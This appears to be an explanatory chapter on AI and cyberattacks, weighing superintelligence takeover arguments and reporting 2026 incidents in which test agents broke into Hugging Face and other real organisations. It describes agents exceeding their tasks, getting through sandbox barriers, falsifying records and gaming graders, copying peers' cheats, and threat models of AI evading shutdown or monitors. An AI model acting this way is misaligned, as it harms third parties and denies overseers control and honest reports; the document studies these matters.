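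Britain hopes to close the gap with Cyber Shield, a planned national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services. Even if it works, it will arrive after the attack tools it is meant to counter. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reported that the NCSC admits it faces "significant delivery challenges".

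The NCSC's reassurance about good practice may also soon be out of date. It describes attacks that use cheap tools to exploit basic mistakes. A week later, the agency responded to the Zero Energy results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Zero Energy had many of the protections that security professionals recommend, but they did not stop GPT-6.2 Astra. Good practice still slows intruders and raises the cost of an attack, but against the best models it may need to include round-the-clock monitoring by people or reliable software.

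Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, has tried to explain why cyberspace has seen plenty of harm but no catastrophe. He told Computer Weekly that a balance has held so far, and that he worries most for now about powerful hacking tools reaching new groups. A small group that neither fears retaliation nor wants to be paid has had little chance of assembling a team as skilled as a government's. If it can rent or download that skill, restraint will protect people less than it has in the past.

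### What people still do

People still set the goals of attacks. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. ThreatRoundup's account of the FBI's December warning likewise says that people pick the targets and supervise the tools.

Criminals also have to collect their money. A ransomware gang must persuade the victim to pay, move the payment where the police cannot seize it, and turn it into something its members can spend. AI can help with the first step. In a case Anthropic reported in August 2025, a criminal used Claude to work out how much to demand from victims and write the ransom notes. The later steps often depend on accomplices, bank accounts and identity documents, so a gang that breaks into ten times as many companies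 may not collect ten times as much money. Spies face a similar limit because someone has to read what they steal and decide what to do about it, although AI can do much of the sorting.

Saboteurs have what they wanted once a power station has shut down, with no ransom to collect or files to read. AI could therefore remove more of the human work from sabotage, the most dangerous kind of attack, than from the most common kinds. The main remaining limits would be the target's defences and any restraint by the attackers.

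Choosing an aim also takes very little time. An operator can write an instruction to attack one company, or every hospital in a country, in about a minute. The number of attacks can therefore grow even if people still choose every aim. OpenAI's highest risk category for hacking, "Critical", includes models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

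A model at that level would be an extremely powerful tool, but someone would still be using it. In the Zero Energy test, the models chose their own route through the network, but AISI chose the network and the goal. In the 2025 spying campaign, people selected the 30 targets and approved the break-ins. Harm from attacks like these counts as harm from hackers or governments, even if AI did nearly all the work.

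An AI system would replace the human attacker only if it pursued an aim that no person had given it. To continue against its operators' wishes, it would also need computing power that they could not switch off. Agents have attacked a network without orders, but that did not happen in the spying campaign or in the autumn attacks that the NCSC and FBI described.

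## Why might a superintelligent system be more dangerous than any human attacker?

A superintelligent system might surpass any team of hackers in skill and numbers, and lack the reasons that criminals and governments have for holding back. It could then be more dangerous than human attackers even if it hated no one. But this argument depends on several claims all being true, and philosophers disagree about whether such a system would seek power at all.

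### The argument in five steps

The worry is almost as old as computers. In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Later writers tried to explain why a machine would seek control and how it could get it. Put together, their argument has five premises:

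1. People will build systems far more capable than themselves.
2. Those systems will pursue goals.
3. The goals may differ from what people want.
4. Almost any goal makes it useful to keep running and to gain resources.
5. People will be unable to stop a system much more capable than they are.

The first premise looks stronger than it used to. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a popular introduction to the subject, acknowledged that no AI could yet pass a first-grade reading test. Ten years later, models were breaking into a hardened test network without help. These models were still not superintelligent, but few people now compare worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, as the AI researcher Andrew Ng once did.

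The second premise is less obvious. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks why a machine that plays chess or directs air traffic would need to want anything. One answer is commercial. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith argues that many valuable jobs require planning, so developers have strong incentives to build systems that make and carry out plans. AI agents already do this. They don't need feelings to be dangerous, as Torres argued in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017). A heat-seeking missile has no emotions, and builders destroy ant colonies without hating ants.

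The third premise starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. A highly intelligent system might have no goal except making paperclips. The thesis does not show that developers will create such a system by accident, so the argument also needs evidence about training. One worry is that people will reward the wrong thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments. Another worry is that a system will learn the wrong goal even when the reward is right, like the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual spot rather than to the coin. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that developers grow AI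 systems through training rather than design them piece by piece, so they cannot be sure what goals they have produced.

The fourth premise, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats Russell's summary of the idea, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It will calculate more if it keeps running, if nobody changes its goal, and if it gets more computers. The same holds if its goal is to make paperclips.

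Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made an early version of this argument in 2008. He warned that unless its makers took great care, even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. On connected technology, those resources would include computing power, money and passwords.

*Superintelligence FAQ* supports the fifth premise by comparing people with lions. Lions are stronger and faster, but people keep them in zoos because we are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds a similar comparison between people and chimpanzees suggestive but not conclusive, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice yet have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the systems they build.

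Isolating the system would solve the problem only if people never used what it produced. The *FAQ* describes a superintelligence in a sealed cave that provides a recipe for a cancer drug. Once doctors inject the drug into millions of people, the system is affecting the outside world. Carlsmith adds that nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, does not try to spread or look for ways around the people containing it.

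### Compared with a gang and a state

Gangs and states have done enormous damage through networks, but both have limits that a superintelligence might not share.

| | Criminal gang | State | Superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Varies, and often relies on basic mistakes by victims | High, with specialists in many fields | Better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, by definition |
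| Number | A small group, plus hired help | Thousands of staff | As many copies as its computers can run |
| Speed | Human speed, except where software does the work | The same, often with months or years of preparation | Potentially much faster at thinking, but not at physical work |
| Coordination | Members may cheat or inform on one another | Agencies may compete or withhold information | Copies could share information quickly and might share a goal |
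| Dependence on people | Needs accomplices and someone to pay | Needs officials, soldiers and taxpayers | Needs people to supply chips, power and repairs unless machines can do it |
| Deterrence | Fears arrest | Fears retaliation and war | May have no territory or population to threaten, but could fear shutdown |

The first row follows from the definition of superintelligence, so it cannot settle the question. Speed is easy to exaggerate. Carlsmith notes that computer chips can switch about ten million times as fast as neurons can fire, and Torres calculated that a simulated brain could do the work of a PhD in under five minutes. These figures are based on the speed of parts and don't show much about how long a whole task takes. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins at AISI took long enough for an alert security team to respond.

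The number of copies may matter more. A state needs decades to raise and train a new expert, but it can copy a trained model's files as soon as it has somewhere to run them. An AI system acting for itself could copy its own files in the same way. Carlsmith also expects copies to coordinate and share information much better than human groups do.

The most worrying difference is that a superintelligent system might be harder to deter. Today's safety seems to depend partly on attackers' restraint, and Carlsmith points out that an AI system might have no "return address" for anyone to retaliate against and might keep backups of itself.

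Electricity, spare parts and new chips all depend on human workers today, so a superintelligent system that wrecked the economy could destroy what it runs on. It might therefore behave well for a long time. But Carlsmith warns that a system with long-term goals could do so only because seizing power was not yet worth the risk, and outsiders might find this hard to tell from good intentions. The system's dependence on workers would also shrink as companies automated their factories and power stations.

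For now, states have advantages that no AI system has. They command armies, control territory, and can order a company to switch off its computers.

### Very large numbers of human-level systems

The fifth premise may not require superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity through sheer numbers.

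The argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Once a company has trained the first human-level system, it can use the same computers to run copies:

number of copies for one year = computation used in training / (computation per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky assumed that training the system would take 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ a second to run. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or a little over 300 million years. With the same computing, the company that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more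 computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

These figures come from estimates for a system arriving in about 2036, and the number of copies depends heavily on them. If each copy needed ten times as much computation to run, there would be about 30 million. If training took only a thousandth as much computation, there would be about 300,000, which is still more than Google's workforce but far too few to rival humanity. Progress that reduces the computation needed to train human-level AI can therefore make the initial population smaller, unless it also reduces the computation needed to run each copy.

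Karnofsky compares the danger to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. They would have no bodies here, but they could operate machines remotely and hire or deceive people on Earth. Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not work, because the AI systems could fake ordinary work for a company while using its computers for their own purposes, or get human allies to rent servers for them.

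Warning signs might not help much either. In many revolutions, people avoid hopeless attacks until they see a chance to act together, and then the fighting spreads quickly. Karnofsky expects AI systems could behave the same way.

Karnofsky sets motive aside by asking readers to assume that "for some weird reason" the systems are trying to overthrow humanity, and then asks whether they could. Even then, being copies of one another could be a weakness, because a test that exposes one copy's plans might expose all of them. A mistake by any one of the hundreds of millions of conspirators could also give the rest away.

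### Would such a system seek power?

Many things would be useful to have but are not worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is not trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk quickly has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk. Bostrom's argument depends on the stronger claim that a system would probably pursue power, not just that power would be useful to it.

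To test this claim, Gallow imagined a perfectly rational AI system with randomly chosen desires and used decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, to work out what it would tend to do. The system would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its current desires, and choices that give it more options later. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

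A simple game shows where the third bias comes from. Each day the system can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and it ranks them at random, it will wait on the first day 80% of the time, because four of its five possible favourites come later.

This supports Bostrom somewhat, but less than it seems to. Gallow describes another game in which the system can end play safely or take a one-in-six risk of death for the chance to choose again. More of its possible plans begin with taking the risk, so a preference for later choices can work against survival. Getting rid of people also might not give a system more choices, since other people create many of the choices anyone faces. And even if a choice becomes more likely, it may still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034,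 but they probably won't pick either.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument depends on systems wanting far more than a little power. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, because people have other values that limit what they will do. To predict a catastrophe, one must show that AI systems would have no such limits.

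Thorstad also criticises a well-known theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They modelled an agent moving between states that each give it a reward, and treated shutdown as a state it can never leave. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour keeping options open over shutting down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can, say, count sheep but from which it can never return. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most ways of shuffling the rewards favour going there. So either developers could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland or, as seems much more likely, counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

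Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim by proving that, under some definitions of power, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. But many positions cannot be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. An agent that would be happy with almost any outcome mainly wants the power to avoid the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to make its few favourites more likely.

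The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any agent would want that unless it was already content or would have to sacrifice too much to get it. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts much more about the systems people fear most, those with a realistic chance of taking over, than about a system surrounded by powerful rivals.

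Other philosophers dispute further parts of the argument. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, which challenges one of the intermediate aims on Bostrom's list. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin says the whole argument needs a clear account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts do not supply one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to support the argument without relying on random goals. It treats people's ability to overrule an AI system as a disadvantage to that system whatever its goals, but concedes that this shows only an incentive and does not predict what the system will do.

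Developers don't pick goals at random, so what training produces probably matters more than any of these proofs. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. When he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give people tumours. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean, which earlier examples often assumed machines would not. It is weaker evidence about how a model will act, because a model can describe the right action and then take another. AI agents have already attacked a network without being told to, though that falls far short of trying to take over the world.

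Training might also hide the problem. Developers can penalise a system whenever they catch it seeking power, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this may reward seeking power discreetly or where nobody is watching.

### Human obstacles and rival systems

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that those abilities will outweigh every other factor. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them.

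They say that many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics ignore such obstacles and treat superintelligence as all-powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected that picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species.

Kapoor and colleagues also question whether AI will soon improve itself without much human help. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks with answers that are easy to check, but they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues do not rule out self-improvement and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

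Their argument is more convincing about takeover than about break-ins. A hospital may need years to adopt an AI system safely, but an intruder using AI doesn't have to wait for that process. Hacking is also unusually easy to check, because a password either works or it doesn't, so it is the kind of work at which they agree AI is improving fast. Keeping control of a country involves factories, supply lines and millions of people who may refuse to cooperate, and there is no quick way to test whether a plan for doing so will work.

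They recommend making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks, alongside efforts to align AI with human goals.

Others hope that competing AI systems will keep one another in check. If many companies and governments have capable systems, no single system can easily overpower the rest. Tarsney's result gives this some support, because seeking power is riskier and less rewarding in a world of strong rivals. Karnofsky replies that a balance among AI systems would not protect people if the systems shared an interest in getting rid of human control and cooperated to do so. The outcome would then depend on the combined strength of all the AI systems compared with that of humanity.

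How well rival AI systems check one another probably depends on how different they are. If most organisations run copies of a few models, one flaw in training could affect them all, as the faulty CrowdStrike update hit many kinds of organisations at once. Systems with different makers and goals would have more reason to expose one another, but they might also strike bargains or fight, and either could harm people.

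### Multiplying the probabilities

Carlsmith tried to quantify the argument by dividing it into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and estimating the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones were true. The final step is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The right-hand columns below show the estimates of someone slightly more or less worried than Carlsmith about each of the first five premises.

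| Premise | Carlsmith | 10 points lower | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford highly capable systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
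| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six together** | **5%** | **2%** | **12%** |

A reader who differs from Carlsmith by only ten percentage points on each of five premises can end up with less than half his result or more than double it. His own low and high estimates gave results ranging from about 1% to about 40%.

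In the same calculation, someone whom Thorstad persuades to cut the probability of the third premise from 40% to 10% gets a total of 1.3%. Kapoor and colleagues' argument applies most directly to the fifth premise, and halving its probability halves the total. Events since 2021 support a higher total. Someone who now considers the first two premises certain, but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith, gets about 10%. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

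Splitting an argument into steps can also bias the answer. People are often reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely, yet six premises at 90% give a combined probability of 53%, and 12 give 28%. They may also forget that each estimate should assume the earlier premises are true. And a catastrophe could happen even if one premise is false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, but he admitted he was already used to his first answer. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were unusually worried about it.

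Even Carlsmith's low figure, a 1% chance by 2070, would be large compared with ordinary risks. It is about one in 5,000 a year, far above the one in a million at which the billion-death threat in the earlier example matched the known one. But Carlsmith was estimating the chance that people permanently lose power, which need not involve a billion deaths. His figure also includes losing power by means such as persuasion, legitimate business and biological weapons, so only part of it is a danger from connected technology.

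## Have AI systems already attacked networks without being told to?

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into a company's servers, although nobody had told them to attack it. In 2015 the interface designer John Underkoffler had argued in the Guardian that machine learning systems lacked any "decision to manipulate the surrounding world". The claim was easy to accept at the time because most AI systems recognised speech, sorted photos or recommended films.

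Whether this refutes Underkoffler depends on what counts as a decision. The agents chose to act on an outside network, and many wrote down their reasons, but there is much less evidence that they had a lasting aim of their own.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, when they were supposed to be taking a hacking test at OpenAI. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

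The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent had to use that flaw to obtain a secret string of text, called a flag, and the instructions ruled out other methods. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. But in May, agents in training had begun leaving one another messages in an internal OpenAI system. In early July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the system, erasing the messages, and then restarted the tests. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a new request for help, and other agents soon found it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About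 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents divided up the work. One passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget, and the second agent then sent hundreds of assignments. On 10 July an agent found login details for Hugging Face accounts, and by the next afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers. They eventually reached dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. The campaign included about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

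### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked so that they could trick the grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

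"Believed" here refers to the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which may not match what caused their behaviour. METR had AI agents sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most of the 100 gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
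| Getting shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. The agent that objected had itself found the Hugging Face login details, so its scruples were inconsistent.

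In its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them went on to do it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it.

### The missing safeguards and how the attack ended

OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. It also did not run its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on this test. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a follow-up test, adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

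The agents still had to overcome some defences. OpenAI had tested the barriers meant to keep them off the internet, and the agents got through by using previously unknown flaws. The incident shows what the models could do against some real controls, but not how they would have behaved with every available safeguard in place.

The attack ended in stages, partly by luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down, but does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a group of its research computers.

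A security alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known its agents were responsible. In late May, one of its teams had noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access, but the people who handled the July outage did not realise how serious this was.

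OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, but they had been attacking other computers for days before it noticed. That delay was the more worrying failure, because being able to switch off a system is of little use until the operator notices a problem.

METR's account calls for caution, especially on the agents' motives. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, agreed to only seven questions, and could remove non-public information. METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. They found that its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

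Some commenters on the report's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, argued that an inquiry on these terms was not truly independent. The broad course of events is fairly well established, because OpenAI's account and the messages both support it. The counts of motives are rougher, and METR did not have time to check them carefully.

### Three real organisations in Anthropic's tests

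OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest break-in dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

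These cases differ from OpenAI's because Anthropic had told the models to break into a fictional target and had wrongly told them that they had no internet access. They had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the test environments.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the systems were real but never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

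Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site for programmers. It had first reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct. Fifteen real systems ran the software before the site removed it about an hour later. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's network.

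The third and newest model, which Anthropic did not name, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded the company was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three unplanned incidents.

Anthropic said it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. This seems fair for the third model but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that its victim was real. Anthropic was also judging its own product, although it said it was arranging a review by METR.

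Other cases soon followed. In early August, Meta disclosed a similar break-in by one of its models (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had attacked "real people and organizations" during tests at AISI. One company's models or one badly built test therefore can't explain all the cases. But they all arose in hacking tests, so they are poor evidence of how often agents doing office work would attack anyone.

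### Were the agents "rogue"?

Veiga defines going rogue as acting beyond the task an AI agent was asked to perform. The agents that attacked Hugging Face clearly did that. But some experts object to the word "rogue" because it also suggests a machine that has turned against its makers. Dubach, for example, argues that 17,600 actions "do not make a rogue AI".

Vishal Misra, the computing professor who said the agents did exactly what they had been trained to do, told Ortutay that they communicated because they had been rewarded for it. OpenAI's findings partly support him. The company trains some models to work in teams, and believes the unauthorised messages began as an extension of that training. Agents also probed the limits of their test environments more often as one training run went on, and training reinforced this behaviour.

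However, "what they were trained to do" can mean either what the training rewarded or what the trainers wanted. Misra is probably right in the first sense, but OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face. A mismatch between what training rewards and what trainers want is a familiar source of misalignment, so the incident is still worrying even if his explanation makes it easier to understand.

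Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence. Other security professionals take a similar view. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Matt Hartman, a former official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told Johnson that companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. The missed warning in May and the monitoring that OpenAI did not use both support the charge of negligence.

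Negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but not why they attacked. If better monitoring is enough to prevent such attacks, the incident is mainly a lesson in security, but agents' inclination to attack will matter much more if future ones learn to avoid the monitors.

Those who take the incident as a serious warning reply that researchers had predicted this kind of harmful action in pursuit of an assigned goal. The LessWrong team member who chose to feature the investigation on the forum wrote that people had predicted such behaviour long ago, and that it was terrifying to see it happen. The agents' goal was only to pass a test, but they sought passwords, computers and control over records because these might help, much like the chess-playing robot in Omohundro's warning.

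Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot, and possibly the last. OpenAI also called it a "warning shot" and said that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

This behaviour was unusually likely because OpenAI had given hacking tasks to very persistent agents, many of the tasks had no solution, and some agents could keep trying for days. The incident confirms that the predicted failure can happen, but not how often it would happen when agents have achievable tasks or a safe way to give up.

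### Finishing a task or pursuing a lasting aim

A student might break into a university office to steal an exam paper and pass, or because they enrolled to sabotage the university. An easier exam would stop only the student who wanted to pass. To show that an AI system resembled the saboteur, one would want to see it pursue the same aim across unrelated tasks, hide that aim from people, or try to keep itself running to achieve it.

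The evidence mostly points to the first kind of behaviour. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it would help them pass. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records METR examined contained faked results. All the fakes METR found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the grader. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to avoid detection by people.

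The agents also did not put their own survival first. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs, because the results might help others cheat. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a capable system will always protect itself, though it fits the weaker claim that systems protect whatever serves their goal.

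Some behaviour is harder to classify. Several agents drifted from their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group. They also adopted goals from one another. One agent had objected to running unauthorised commands on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

The group's projects could also outlast any one agent. Agents passed on their notes before their runs ended, and a later set of agents found the message board after 13 July and adopted some of its methods. The effort could continue without any single agent having a lasting aim. A defender who shut down one agent, or even a hundred, might find others carrying on the same work.

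Nobody outside OpenAI has established how these tendencies arose or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents and have the "motives" behind the most serious ones examined.

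On current evidence, Underkoffler's claim is no longer true of AI systems if a decision means choosing to act on the outside world, though it may still be true if a decision requires a goal that did not come from an assigned task.

### How cheating spreads between agents

"Peers doing it" may have been a real cause of the behavior, not just an excuse. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents cheat more after seeing others do so. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading rather than doing the task properly. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the striking results afterwards.

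Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents could also see a record of their teammates' work, including whether the system had accepted it.

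| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| An empty team record and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, almost always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

These figures come from several experiments, but the differences are too large to dismiss. The label clearly mattered, because agents copied an identical cheat much more often when they could see in the record that the system had accepted it. Vaid suggests that agents treat the label as permission. Agents can also learn a working method from seeing a cheat, which may explain why some copied it even after a reviewer had rejected it. So catching one cheat is not enough if other agents can still see how it was done.

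To see how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the following rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Warnings reduced cheating, which reached only 12% when honest agents in the networks pointed out the faulty test. In a smaller experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did so after one warning, and two after a second. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Agents may therefore need to object early, which almost none of the agents at OpenAI did.

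Agents in the experiments cheated more often after seeing an accepted cheat, but most of this effect seems to have come from what they had just seen rather than from a lasting change in what they pursued. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

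Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of cheating in all 84 cases in which it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other research in which the older Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results make the spread of misconduct at OpenAI easier to understand, but writing dishonest code is very different from attacking a company.

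### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five repeats of every variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the grading, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

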